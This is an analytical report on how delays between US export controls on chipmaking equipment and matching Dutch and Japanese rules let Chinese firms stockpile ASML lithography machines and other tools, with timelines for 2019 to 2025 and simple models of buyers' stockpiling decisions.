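# Time lags between US and allied export controls, and the stockpiling of chips and chipmaking machines they allow

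## What is being controlled, and which dates make up a lag

Export controls are laws that require a firm to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since 2018 the United States has used them to slow China's progress in advanced computer chips. Much of the equipment for making such chips comes from the Netherlands, Japan and other allied countries, but their governments have usually adopted matching rules months or years later. In the meantime, Chinese firms can keep buying from the allied suppliers and buy more than they immediately need.

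China has no confirmed machine for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing chips, but it has several hundred of the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV). WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), a German news report, cites an estimate of about 343 by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines in commercial use and nearly all the immersion ones. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives in 2026 that Washington believed an EUV machine could be running in China. Nobody has made evidence for this public, and ASML says it has never shipped one there, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). Timing explains much of the difference between the two generations. The Dutch government blocked EUV before the first delivery to China, but restricted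 immersion DUV model by model while deliveries continued.

### How the two kinds of machine print a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine, or scanner, projects a master image of the circuit onto a light-sensitive coating and repeats it until a grid of chips covers the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath, deposit new material and measure the result. The wafer then returns to a scanner for the next layer. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres count more than 80 lithography steps for a modern 7-nanometre chip in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

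An anonymous lithography engineer, Lithos Graphien, in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023), gives the formula for the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

resolution = k1 × wavelength ÷ lens size

The factor k1 measures how blurred the image is. Immersion DUV machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer makes the lens behave like a larger one, with a size factor of 1.35. At the lowest usable k1, 0.27, the resolution is about 38 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and a standard EUV machine has a resolution of about 13 nanometres. Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors. It produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. The American Enterprise Institute report puts the price of each EUV machine at $150 million to $400 million.

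A name like "7 nanometres" labels a generation of chips and only roughly tracks the size of anything on them, but the critical layers of such a chip are too fine to print in a single immersion exposure. Chipmakers use multi-patterning instead, printing some of the lines in one exposure and the lines between them in another. At 7 nanometres, a handful of layers need three or four passes, and each pass has to land within a few nanometres of the one before. A factory can reduce the alignment error, called "overlay", by sending a wafer through the same scanner every time, by measuring more often, or by stripping off a bad image and printing it again. All of these use up scanner time. According to Lithos Graphien, a factory that redoes 30 percent of its exposures needs 30 percent more scanners for the same output.

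So a chipmaker without EUV can partly make up for less capable machines by using more of them, which is one reason to want a lot of them. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022 without any EUV machines. But the American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's next process, at 5 nanometres, costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC, and that as few as a fifth of the chips work.

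An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data fast enough for its processor. Ordinary memory, which sits further away, is too slow and leaves the processor idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires. A country that can make good processors but cannot get HBM still cannot build many AI chips.

### Who supplies what

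Five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's 2025 report on sales to China, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. They are ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

| Place | What its firms supply | Main firms | Other possible sellers |
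|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV and immersion DUV machines | ASML | EUV: none. Immersion: Nikon |
| Japan | Lithography machines; coating, etching, deposition and cleaning machines | Nikon, Canon, Tokyo Electron | ASML; the American toolmakers |
| United States | Etching, deposition and measuring machines; AI chip designs | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Nvidia | Tokyo Electron for many machines |
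| South Korea | HBM and other memory | SK hynix, Samsung | Micron (United States) |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of advanced chips to other firms' designs | TSMC | Samsung, Intel |

Germany belongs on the map too, one step further back, since Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of the optics in ASML's machines.

The last column matters most for timing. When a product has only one seller worldwide, one government can stop the supply, as the Dutch government did with EUV. When two countries sell close substitutes, a control by one of them mostly moves orders to the other. Gina Raimondo, US commerce secretary until January 2025, said she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea". The Select Committee found that the non-American toolmakers earned substantially more from Chinese firms on US restriction lists as Washington tightened the rules for American toolmakers.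 That is consistent with diversion but doesn't prove it, because Chinese purchases from all five companies combined rose by 66 percent between 2022 and 2024.

A cleaner case comes from Japan, which in 2019 began to require individual licences for several chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the licences did not apply. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), takes this example from a World Bank analysis.

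How good a substitute has to be is open to dispute. Estimates of ASML's share of immersion machines run from 90 percent, in the American Enterprise Institute report, to 98.7 percent, at Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), the engineer behind *Litho World & Commerce*, now argues that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's and that advanced factories still won't take them. If so, leaving Japan out of a lithography control would weaken it less than the table suggests. But those factories have been able to choose ASML, and a Chinese factory without that option would have only Nikon to turn to.

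### Licences, lists and the reach of American law

An export licence permits a particular sale. The seller applies, and officials look at the goods, the buyer and the intended use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of goods that need a licence. A licence requirement becomes a ban in practice when officials work from a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant shows a reason to approve. BIS generally applies this presumption to controlled chips for China. Allen and Goldston cite a 2023 report that Japan would not apply it under its own equipment rules, so two rules that list the same machines can have different effects.

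The Entity List names companies, institutions and people that sellers need a licence from BIS to supply, even with goods that other Chinese buyers can get without one. The list's weakness is that a new or unlisted firm can place the order instead. In early 2025 Allen and Goldston found no ally that had publicly put comparable controls on Chinese chip and AI firms, and EU countries had no such instrument other than sanctions. Later that year the Select Committee noted that the Netherlands and Japan did restrict some specified machines by customer.

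Two further rules extend American law to goods made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, US export law covers a foreign product if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for goods going to China. The rule would not normally cover a Dutch machine with 15 percent American content. Washington can lower the threshold, and in October 2023 removed it for certain lithography systems, including ASML's NXT:1980Di, according to the South China Morning Post's *How latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link*.

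The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers goods based on how they were made, regardless of their American content. It applies to goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that are made with equipment that is itself such a product. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip, and defined "American-origin" so broadly that practically every chip qualifies.

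In principle, the United States could stop most allied shipments on the day its own rule takes effect. It exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for chipmaking equipment, and relied on those two to write their own rules. But it applied the FDPR to high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. A lag therefore arises where the United States chooses or has to wait for an ally's law.

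### From the first leak to the last shipment

Suppose an American company and one in an allied country both sell the same etching machine, Machine A, and the US government decides to keep it from China. The dates here are invented, but the order of events is typical.

| Date | Event | Position of a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | First leak: a newspaper reports the plan | Expects a control; can order extra from both sellers |
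| September, year 1 | US announcement | Knows which machines the US rule covers |
| October, year 1 | US rule takes effect | Loses the American seller |
| February, year 2 | Political deal between Washington and the ally | Expects to lose the allied seller too, at an unknown date |
| July, year 2 | Ally publishes its rule | Knows the date and the exact scope |
| October, year 2 | Ally's rule takes effect | Can buy only under a licence |
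| December, year 2 | Last permitted shipment, under a licence the seller already held | Has lost both sellers |

The *lag* runs from the date the US rule takes effect to the date the ally's matching rule stops shipments. Here it is 14 months, from October of year 1 to December of year 2. Comparing only the two effective dates would give 12 months. The *window* is the full period when the buyer expects a control and can still buy. It opens with the leak and lasts 23 months. Its last part includes a *grace period*, the three months between the ally publishing its rule and the rule taking effect.

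Real sequences are less tidy, and the first date is the hardest to determine. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* recounts that in 2019 the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to remove American technology from its production. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, so it was preparing years before there was a rule from which to measure a lag.

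A political deal can also come long before a published rule, which takes legal work. After the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to restrict lithography machines, the research firm SemiAnalysis described the agreement as still verbal, with no indication of how old a DUV machine had to be to be exempt. Allies traditionally act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states, including Russia, that agrees on common control lists by consensus. Adding an item can take up to three years, according to Allen and Goldston. The Dutch and Japanese governments used national powers instead, so Allen and Goldston don't accept that a lack of legal authority fully explains the delay.

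The last shipment can come after the effective date if sellers still hold valid licences, or before it if the government revokes them. The Dutch government, for example, revoked part of a licence it had granted ASML for two DUV models.

### When a coverage gap looks like a lag

A second machine, Machine B, is a less precise version of Machine A. The US rule covers both machines but the ally's rule covers only A, so the allied company can still sell B to China in year 3, and in year 10 if nothing changes. A *coverage gap* like this one, a difference in which goods or buyers the two governments restrict, does not close just because time passes.

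This case can easily be mistaken afterwards for a three-year lag. If the ally adds Machine B to its list in October of year 4, a chronology will show a US rule in year 1 and an allied rule in year 4. But the ally had published its own rule and left B out, so for most of that time it was not on its way to matching the US rule. The scope of the ally's first rule distinguishes the two cases. They may feel the same to the buyer, since anyone who suspects that the ally will eventually add B has a reason to stock up on it.

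ASML's NXT:1980i series, which makes up most of China's immersion fleet, is a real example of Machine B. The American Enterprise Institute describes a two-year window for stockpiling between the US controls of October 2022 and a Dutch extension in September 2024. That window is reasonable, because buyers could see more rules coming, but the lag for this machine was not two years, because the US did not restrict it at first. Lithos Graphien explains that the 2022 US rule covered scanners with a resolution of 45 nanometres or finer but fixed k1 at 0.35, which gives immersion scanners a resolution of 50 nanometres (0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35). By that calculation, none of them needed a licence. The 2023 Dutch rule depended in practice on overlay, with a limit of 1.5 nanometres, and did not restrict the series either. Washington first restricted these machines in October 2023, for a select group of Chinese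 chipmakers. The two governments' rules then differed in scope for eleven months, although the abolition of the de minimis threshold let BIS apply its own rule to ASML directly.

The Dutch extension did not end the sales either. Ball (2025) told a House committee that the Netherlands still allowed exports of the NXT:1980i to certain Chinese firms for making older kinds of chip. According to the estimate that WinFuture reports, deliveries of the model were about level between 2024 and 2025. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (Nie et al., 2025), from the Center for a New American Security, also says that the newest immersion machines are off limits to all of China, while the older ones are off limits only to particular firms. Faster procedures in The Hague would have done little about those sales, since the rules permitted them.

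## How Dutch and Japanese controls followed the American ones, 2019 to 2025

### EUV: a licence that ran out

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, priced at about $150 million, to a customer in China that press reports named as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, describes how US officials spent the following year trying to stop the delivery. The Commerce Department first audited the machine to see whether the US could block the sale itself, but one of Reuters' sources said that American parts made up less than 25 percent of its value, so the US could not use the de minimis rule to do so. US officials then tried to persuade the Dutch, in at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale in June 2019, and on 18 July,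 during a visit to the White House, Rutte received a classified intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology.

By then the licence had expired, unused, on 30 June. The Dutch government did not grant a new one in the eight weeks in which it would normally have considered a renewal, and ASML was still waiting for an answer in January 2020. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the Wassenaar list already included lithography machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. Every EUV export therefore needed a licence, and the government could stop the sale by not granting one, without writing a new rule.

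The Dutch defence ministry set out its reasons in an internal memo of October 2020, which Allen and Goldston quote. The ministry concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. It also noted that the United States, the Netherlands' most important security partner, had made an emphatic appeal.

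China was therefore unable to stockpile EUV machines, but it came close to getting one. ASML could legally have delivered the machine at any time before 30 June 2019, and if it had done so that spring, China would now have at least one.

US officials have said little about why they suspected in June 2026 that China has an EUV machine. Some told Bloomberg anonymously that they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, and mentioned exports of EUV-related equipment. Gore-Langton reports that they declined to show evidence because the information was sensitive, and that US officials had voiced similar suspicions before without producing any. Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that ASML's denial also covers any part specially designed for an EUV machine.

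The size and complexity of an EUV machine support ASML's position and give good reason to doubt that a whole one reached China unnoticed. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes, has around 100,000 components and travels in several cargo planes, and the buyer then needs help to install, calibrate and maintain it. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, found that some industry observers ridiculed the idea. The case against the charge about parts is weaker because parts are much easier to move, although Tom's Hardware considers it impossible to build a working machine from spares. China may also have an EUV machine that ASML never made. Shah and colleagues mention a Reuters report of December 2025 about a prototype that a team of former ASML engineers built in China. A sighting of that prototype would not mean that the Dutch control had failed.

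### Immersion DUV: from Washington to The Hague and Tokyo

Immersion machines were not on the Wassenaar list. A control on them needed new rules, and the Americans wrote theirs first.

On 7 October 2022 BIS published rules covering two groups of chipmaking machines. The first was 11 types of machine useful only for making advanced chips, for which Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. The second, much larger group was machines that can make both old and new kinds of chip. These required a licence only if the factory made processors at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, whose 14-nanometre plants could no longer expect to buy American machines from either group, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy from the second. The rules also required American citizens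 and companies to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese factory, even if the equipment was entirely foreign.

None of this stopped ASML from sending immersion machines to China, because the American definition of resolution, with its k1 of 0.35, excluded them. BIS may have followed the Wassenaar list, which has the same 45-nanometre limit and, on CSIS's reading, also excludes immersion machines.

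The Biden administration had consulted its allies before October 2022 but acted without them. In late January 2023 it reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. The three governments published no text, and some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because details were still open. CSIS's sources confirmed that Dutch and Japanese companies would not backfill (supply the machines that American companies could no longer sell) and that both governments would restrict advanced lithography. CSIS inferred at the time that the restrictions would cover immersion machines in general, but the first Dutch rule left out the model that China had most of.

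The first public announcement came on 8 March 2023, when the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament by letter that the government would control some DUV machines. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* notes that the letter did not mention China, Japan or the United States. Later that month Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment, made by companies such as Nikon, Tokyo Electron and Screen. The list included tools for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. Japan required a licence for every destination to avoid singling out China. Its rule took effect on 23 July.

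The Dutch rule followed on 1 September. The government gazette had printed it on 30 June as Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). The rule covers a 193-nanometre machine that meets two conditions:

- a resolution of 45 nanometres or finer, calculated with a k1 of 0.25
- an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, measured on a single machine.

With that k1, an immersion machine has a resolution of about 36 nanometres (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35), so all immersion machines meet the first condition. The official text joins the two conditions with an "and", so overlay decides which of these machines need a licence. The NXT:2000i and later models need one, but the rule exempted the NXT:1980i from the start. Graphien mistakenly thought that the resolution limit had banned every immersion machine on paper and that the Dutch government was not enforcing it.

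The Dutch government let ASML keep shipping even the newer machines after 1 September, until the end of 2023, Che reports in *Chinese chip makers can import critical ASML tools until 2024*. Shortly before the end of that year, the government withdrew part of a licence for two of the models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024).

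In October 2023 the United States issued another rule, which required ASML to apply to Washington for a licence to sell the NXT:1980i to some advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over licensing on 7 September 2024 with Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), which added machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, including the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

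| Machines | Allied measure | Date | Days after 7 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Dutch licence expired and not renewed | 30 June 2019 | None (over three years earlier) |
| 23 types of Japanese equipment, including lithography machines | Japanese rule | 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| ASML NXT:2000i and later immersion models | First Dutch rule | 1 September 2023 | 329 |
| ASML NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Second Dutch rule | 7 September 2024 | 701 |

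The last column counts from the first American rule. A strict lag would count from the date when the United States restricted the same machine. Counted that way, the lag for the NXT:1980i shrinks to about eleven months, and the lag for the NXT:2000i and later models disappears, because the Dutch licence requirement came a month before the American one. The longer counts are still useful, because from October 2022 every buyer could see that the United States was serious and would ask its allies to join in.

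### Was the window two years long?

The American Enterprise Institute's two-year window for stockpiling, from October 2022 to September 2024, matches the 701 days in the last row of the table, so it is right for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It is too long for the newer models, which needed a Dutch licence after 329 days, though ASML had permission to ship them until day 450, the last day of 2023. For Japanese equipment, the period was under ten months.

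The time available to order an NXT:1980i freely also depended on the buyer. A Chinese factory covered by the American rule of October 2023 had about one year. A factory making older chips had the full two years, and could often still get a licence afterwards. The change for ASML in September 2024 was largely in which government it had to ask for a licence. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* says the Netherlands "took the file back" at that point. The Dutch rule was broader on paper, since it required a licence for exports to any country outside the EU.

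October 2022 is also a late starting point. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the US government, had publicly recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for exports of both EUV and immersion machines to China. SMIC could tell from that recommendation which machines were at risk. Counted from then, the window for the NXT:1980i was more than two and a half years.

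The Dutch government kept adding to its control list after it covered lithography. On 15 January 2025 it announced that the list would also cover certain measuring and testing equipment and software for optimising production. The change took effect on 1 April 2025 and left existing licences in place (Staatscourant, 2025). Another order replaced the list again later that year, with transition terms for licences granted before 15 November (Staatscourant, 2025). Japan added certain electron microscopes and the technology for a newer type of transistor in September 2024, and proposed 21 more items in January 2025, according to Allen and Goldston.

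### Where the 329 days went

The Dutch dates make it possible to split up the delay before the first rule:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating and deciding | 7 October 2022 to 8 March 2023 | 152 |
| Drafting the rule | 8 March to 30 June 2023 | 114 |
| Notice before it applied | 30 June to 1 September 2023 | 63 |

The government made no public commitment until nearly half of the time had passed. ASML could then ship under licence for another 121 days.

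BIS can skip most of these stages. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it wide powers to control goods that are not on the Wassenaar list. It can also issue a rule without first publishing a draft for comment, so a buyer may learn about an American control on the day it starts. Japan's trade ministry announced its list in March 2023, but the rule took effect nearly four months later because the ministry took public comments and gave exporters notice.

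Dutch law is slower than American law but does not require a long wait. The 2023 rule took effect 63 days after publication because it mentions a minimum period between the two. Schreinemacher defended the notice as good for business, saying in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) that companies should know what to expect and have time to adapt. The notice also gives customers time to place orders before the rule takes effect.

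The Dutch government published its second rule in the gazette on 6 September 2024 and applied it the next day, which shows that the notice period could be cut. According to the explanatory note, officials had involved the industry in preparing the change, and it took effect at once to spare the industry considerable disadvantages. One likely reason shorter notice would help is that ASML already needed American permission for many of these sales and preferred to deal with its own government.

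The paperwork was not much of an obstacle either. For the 2023 rule, the ministry expected 24 licence applications at first, about 20 a year after that, and a one-off cost to industry of at most €334,000. For the extension, it expected nine applications at first and then five a year.

### What the allies' laws allow

These governments usually add items to their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which normally makes changes only once a year. That route was unavailable in 2022 because Russia, after invading Ukraine, made clear that it would veto changes, according to CSIS. An EU-wide control would not have been much easier to adopt. The European Commission says it lacks the legal power to adopt uniform export controls, and EU sanctions need the agreement of all member states.

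The Netherlands and Japan therefore had to use national powers. EU law lets a member state require a licence for goods that are not on the common list, but at first it was unclear which provision the Dutch would use. ASML believed that parliament would have to pass a new law. CSIS pointed to Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which concerns weapons of mass destruction. It thought that American officials stressed the link between chips and nuclear weapons partly to help the Dutch make that case. The Dutch government used Article 9, which allows controls for reasons of public security. This let Schreinemacher issue the rule by ministerial order, without a vote in parliament, where the coalition had a thin majority. Japan also used an existing law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949.

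So both governments could list a machine, but they lacked several of the other powers that BIS uses. The table summarises Allen and Goldston's comparison as of early 2025.

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a licence for goods not on the Wassenaar list | Yes | Yes, for public security or human rights | Yes, for international peace and security |
| List particular buyers | Yes, the Entity List | No, except through sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
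| Control unlisted goods by their use in advanced chipmaking | Yes, since October 2022 | No | No |
| Stop citizens from helping advanced chipmakers | Yes, since October 2022 | No | No |
| Control goods made abroad with its technology | Yes, the FDPR | No | No |

A Dutch official can still consider the buyer when deciding on a licence, but only if the machine is on the control list. BIS can restrict everything that goes to a particular factory, including machines it has never listed. The Dutch government has to publish a technical description of each machine it controls, and anything just outside that description can be exported without a licence until the next rule. In 2023 the limit was an overlay of 1.50 nanometres, and raising it to 2.40 took a new order.

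The trilateral deal also leaves gaps that do not close with time. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the Commerce Department, described three of them to a Senate committee in February 2023. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced Chinese factories, neither government would have an equivalent of the Entity List, and neither would specifically control supplies to Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment.

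The Dutch and Japanese governments already had the powers they eventually used, so the need for new powers does not explain the 152-day delay before the Dutch letter. Allen and Goldston leave open whether the cause was clumsy American diplomacy or a lack of political will among the allies.

### Revenue and retaliation

The Netherlands and Japan stood to lose large sales in China. About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024, and China accounted for 42 percent of ASML's net sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to TNW. Both figures date from after the first controls, which may themselves have increased Chinese demand, but they still show why the Dutch and Japanese governments would bargain over every model on the list. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the national security case for the restrictions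 was getting harder to make and that he saw economic motives behind them.

In March 2023 the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, said that the Dutch plans would "not be without consequences", and China's foreign ministry threatened to retaliate against both the Netherlands and Japan. The threat was plausible, since China opened a cybersecurity review of the American memory maker Micron and, according to reports cited by CSIS, was considering restrictions on technology for processing rare earths, metals whose world market it dominates.

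The Dutch and Japanese governments dealt with this by not publicly linking their controls to Washington or Beijing. The text of the January deal stayed secret, and neither government named China when it announced its rules. Japan's trade minister said his country had no particular country in mind. This may have reduced the risk of retaliation, but it also left everyone outside the governments, including the affected companies, unsure for months exactly which machines the deal covered. Buyers therefore had reason to order any machine that might be covered.

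American pressure continued after the deal. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said in Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from President Trump. His trade minister, Reinette Klever, instead says in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that she decided on the 2024 extension "for reasons of security". Both explanations can be true, and the Dutch defence ministry had been worried about advanced chips since at least 2020. But the timing fits American pressure better, since each Dutch rule on lithography followed an American request or rule.

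### Should the United States have moved first?

The Biden administration chose to start its controls before the Netherlands and Japan were ready, rather than wait so that all three countries' controls could start on the same day. CSIS called the decision "a major diplomatic gamble".

The main argument for acting alone was speed. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were already buying equipment as quickly as they could. Every month of negotiation would have given them another month to buy American machines as well as Dutch and Japanese ones. A unilateral control could also do real damage, because American companies had no foreign competitors for the 11 types of advanced machine. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the lost equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. On that estimate, American controls could remain effective without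 allied ones for a few months, but not for several years.

The other argument is that giving up its own companies' sales first gave the administration leverage, because it could show the allies that it was not asking them to bear costs it would not bear itself. Without that, there might have been no deal. The 2021 recommendation to control immersion machines had not led to any Dutch or Japanese rule by October 2022, when the United States acted first, but a deal followed in less than four months. CSIS argues that European attitudes had also changed, with the Dutch and others gaining confidence in the United States and becoming warier of China after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

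The EUV case counts somewhat against the idea that the United States has to impose its own controls first. In 2019 American officials had no rule that covered the machine, and private pressure was enough to get the Dutch to block its export. But they were asking for much less than they did with immersion machines. The Dutch government only had to withhold one licence for a product that it already controlled and that had earned ASML nothing in China. To restrict immersion machines, it had to write a new rule and accept the loss of sales that ASML was already making.

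While the American controls stood alone, Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling to China. Allen and Goldston say that the delay harmed American goals and allowed a "massive stockpiling effort". They cite a Financial Times analysis of customs data, which found that Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment for June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. The administration also ran a greater risk, that a Dutch or Japanese company might find it worthwhile to develop the machines China could no longer buy from American companies, and then use them to compete with those companies in other markets. An American official admitted in October 2022 that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

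Acting alone may also have made the American rule worse. If Graphien is right that its definition of resolution was a mistake, officials who knew ASML's machines might have caught it. The Dutch rule used a k1 value that did cover immersion machines. But a correct definition would probably not have achieved much in 2022, because the 25 percent threshold limited what BIS could do about machines built in the Netherlands. Reuters had reported in November 2019 that the Commerce Department was considering a lower threshold for some cases, but the department did not remove the threshold for these lithography machines until October 2023. Part of the delay therefore resulted from an American decision not to remove it earlier.

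Whether the United States was right to act before its allies depends on the machine. For the 11 types that only American companies made, acting first cut off the supply at once, and waiting would have given Chinese buyers more time. For immersion lithography, acting first stopped no shipments, so it was useful only if it led the allies to adopt their rules sooner. The drawback is any extra buying the announcement set off, which may have been modest, since Chinese companies were already buying ahead.

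The choice of who went first can also explain at most 329 of the 701 days, because the first Dutch rule took effect on day 329. The remaining 372 days resulted from what that rule covered.

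## How a buyer decides how much to stock up

A Chinese factory making older chips could buy ASML's NXT:1980i freely for 701 days after the first American rule. A delay that long leads to a large stockpile only if the factory wants more machines than it currently needs and ASML can deliver them.

### When buying early pays

Buying a machine early works like insurance. The firm accepts a certain cost now to avoid a larger loss that may never come, and on average it gains when

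p × L > C

- p is the probability that the firm loses access to the machine before the date when it would otherwise have bought it.
- L is the profit it would lose by not having the machine, after deducting the price it would have paid. If the firm can buy a substitute, L is only the difference between the two.
- C is the extra cost of buying early: interest on the price, storage, and the value the machine loses while it waits.

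Suppose a hypothetical machine costs $60 million and a factory will need it in a year. If the factory buys it now, interest at 5 percent costs $3 million, and storage and ageing cost another 10 percent of the price, or $6 million. The cost of buying early, C, is therefore $9 million. If the factory would lose $90 million in profit without the machine, buying early pays once the probability of a control within the year exceeds 10 percent.

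*Import Stockpiling and Anticipated Tariff Changes* (Riker 2019) models the same choice for a tariff that importers know is coming. When storage and interest cost 5 percent each, importers store about 15 percent of their purchases before a 25 percent tariff, but nothing before a 10 percent tariff, because storage and interest together cost slightly more than the tariff. They also store nothing before the 25 percent tariff if storage costs 20 percent, or if foreign suppliers would cut their prices rather than their output and so absorb most of the tariff.

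An export ban gives firms a stronger reason to stock up than a tariff does. An importer can always pay the tariff, so it never loses more than that amount on each unit. A chipmaker that cannot get a machine at any price may lose several times what the machine costs, and the supplier cannot offer a discount to keep the sale.

### How many machines the buyer wants, and how many it can get

The first extra machine is worth more than the fiftieth, which may stay in its crate because the factory lacks the space or engineers to run it. Suppose the first is worth $90 million to the invented factory and each further one $1 million less. If the factory puts the probability of a control at 20 percent, it would buy about 45 extra machines, because the expected loss from going without each further machine is below $9 million. At 30 percent, it would buy about 60.

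The supplier may not be able to deliver that many, so there is a ceiling on the stock:

extra stock = the smaller of (M − N) × W and D

M is the most machines the supplier can deliver to this buyer in a month, N is the number the buyer normally takes each month, W is the length of the window in months, and D is the number of extra machines the buyer wants.

Suppose the factory normally buys 3 machines a month, the supplier can deliver at most 7.5 a month, and the window lasts 11 months. The factory can then get 4.5 × 11, or about 50 extra machines, equal to 16.5 months of normal purchases. If it wants only 45 extra, demand sets the limit. Once it thinks a control is more than about 22 percent likely, it wants more machines than it can get, so a further rise in that probability doesn't increase the stock. A leak that turns a likely control into a certain one may therefore do little harm, but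 a leak that comes half a year earlier does a lot of harm because it lengthens the window.

The table changes one number at a time and assumes that the buyer wants everything it can get.

| Invented case | Maximum deliveries a month | Window in months | Extra machines | Months of normal purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7.5 | 11 | 49.5 | 16.5 |
| Half the window | 7.5 | 5.5 | 24.8 | 8.3 |
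| Twice the window | 7.5 | 22 | 99 | 33 |
| Half the maximum rate | 3.75 | 11 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Twice the maximum rate | 15 | 11 | 132 | 44 |

Increasing the delivery rate adds more to the stockpile than lengthening the window by the same percentage. The factory would have bought the first three machines each month anyway, so any increase in the maximum rate goes entirely into the stockpile. With a rate of 7.5 machines a month and a window of 11 months, a 10 percent higher rate adds 17 percent to the stockpile, while a 10 percent longer window adds 10 percent. But a supplier of complex machines can rarely double its output within a year, while the windows for some ASML models were twice as long as for others, depending on which models the Dutch government restricted first.

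### Order books and late orders

A control stops shipments, so an order helps the buyer only if the machine ships before the control takes effect. In the invented timeline for Machine A, the window ran for 23 months from the leak. If the seller needs a year to build each machine, the extra machines ordered because of the leak start to ship after 12 months. That leaves 11 months of extra deliveries, and any order placed after month 11 is too late.

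If a machine takes a year to build, a three-month grace period is too short to fill a new order, but it still lets the seller ship three more months of earlier orders. At the rates in the example, that means 13 or 14 extra machines.

How much a buyer can stockpile depends partly on the supplier's backlog of orders from other customers. If those customers have booked every production slot, the buyer can't get deliveries much faster than normal, however much it is willing to pay, so it cannot stockpile. If they postpone their orders in a downturn, their slots become free. A buyer that ordered years ago already has a place in the queue when the window opens, so firms that expect controls have a reason to order more than they are sure to need, as long as they can cancel cheaply.

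### Goods that run out and machines that stay

A stockpile worth 16.5 months of purchases has a different effect for memory than for machines. A maker of AI chips uses up its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because each stack goes into one processor. If it uses 100,000 stacks a month and has 1.65 million stored when a control takes effect, it can continue for 16.5 months. Then it has to stop, unless it has rationed its supply or found another supplier.

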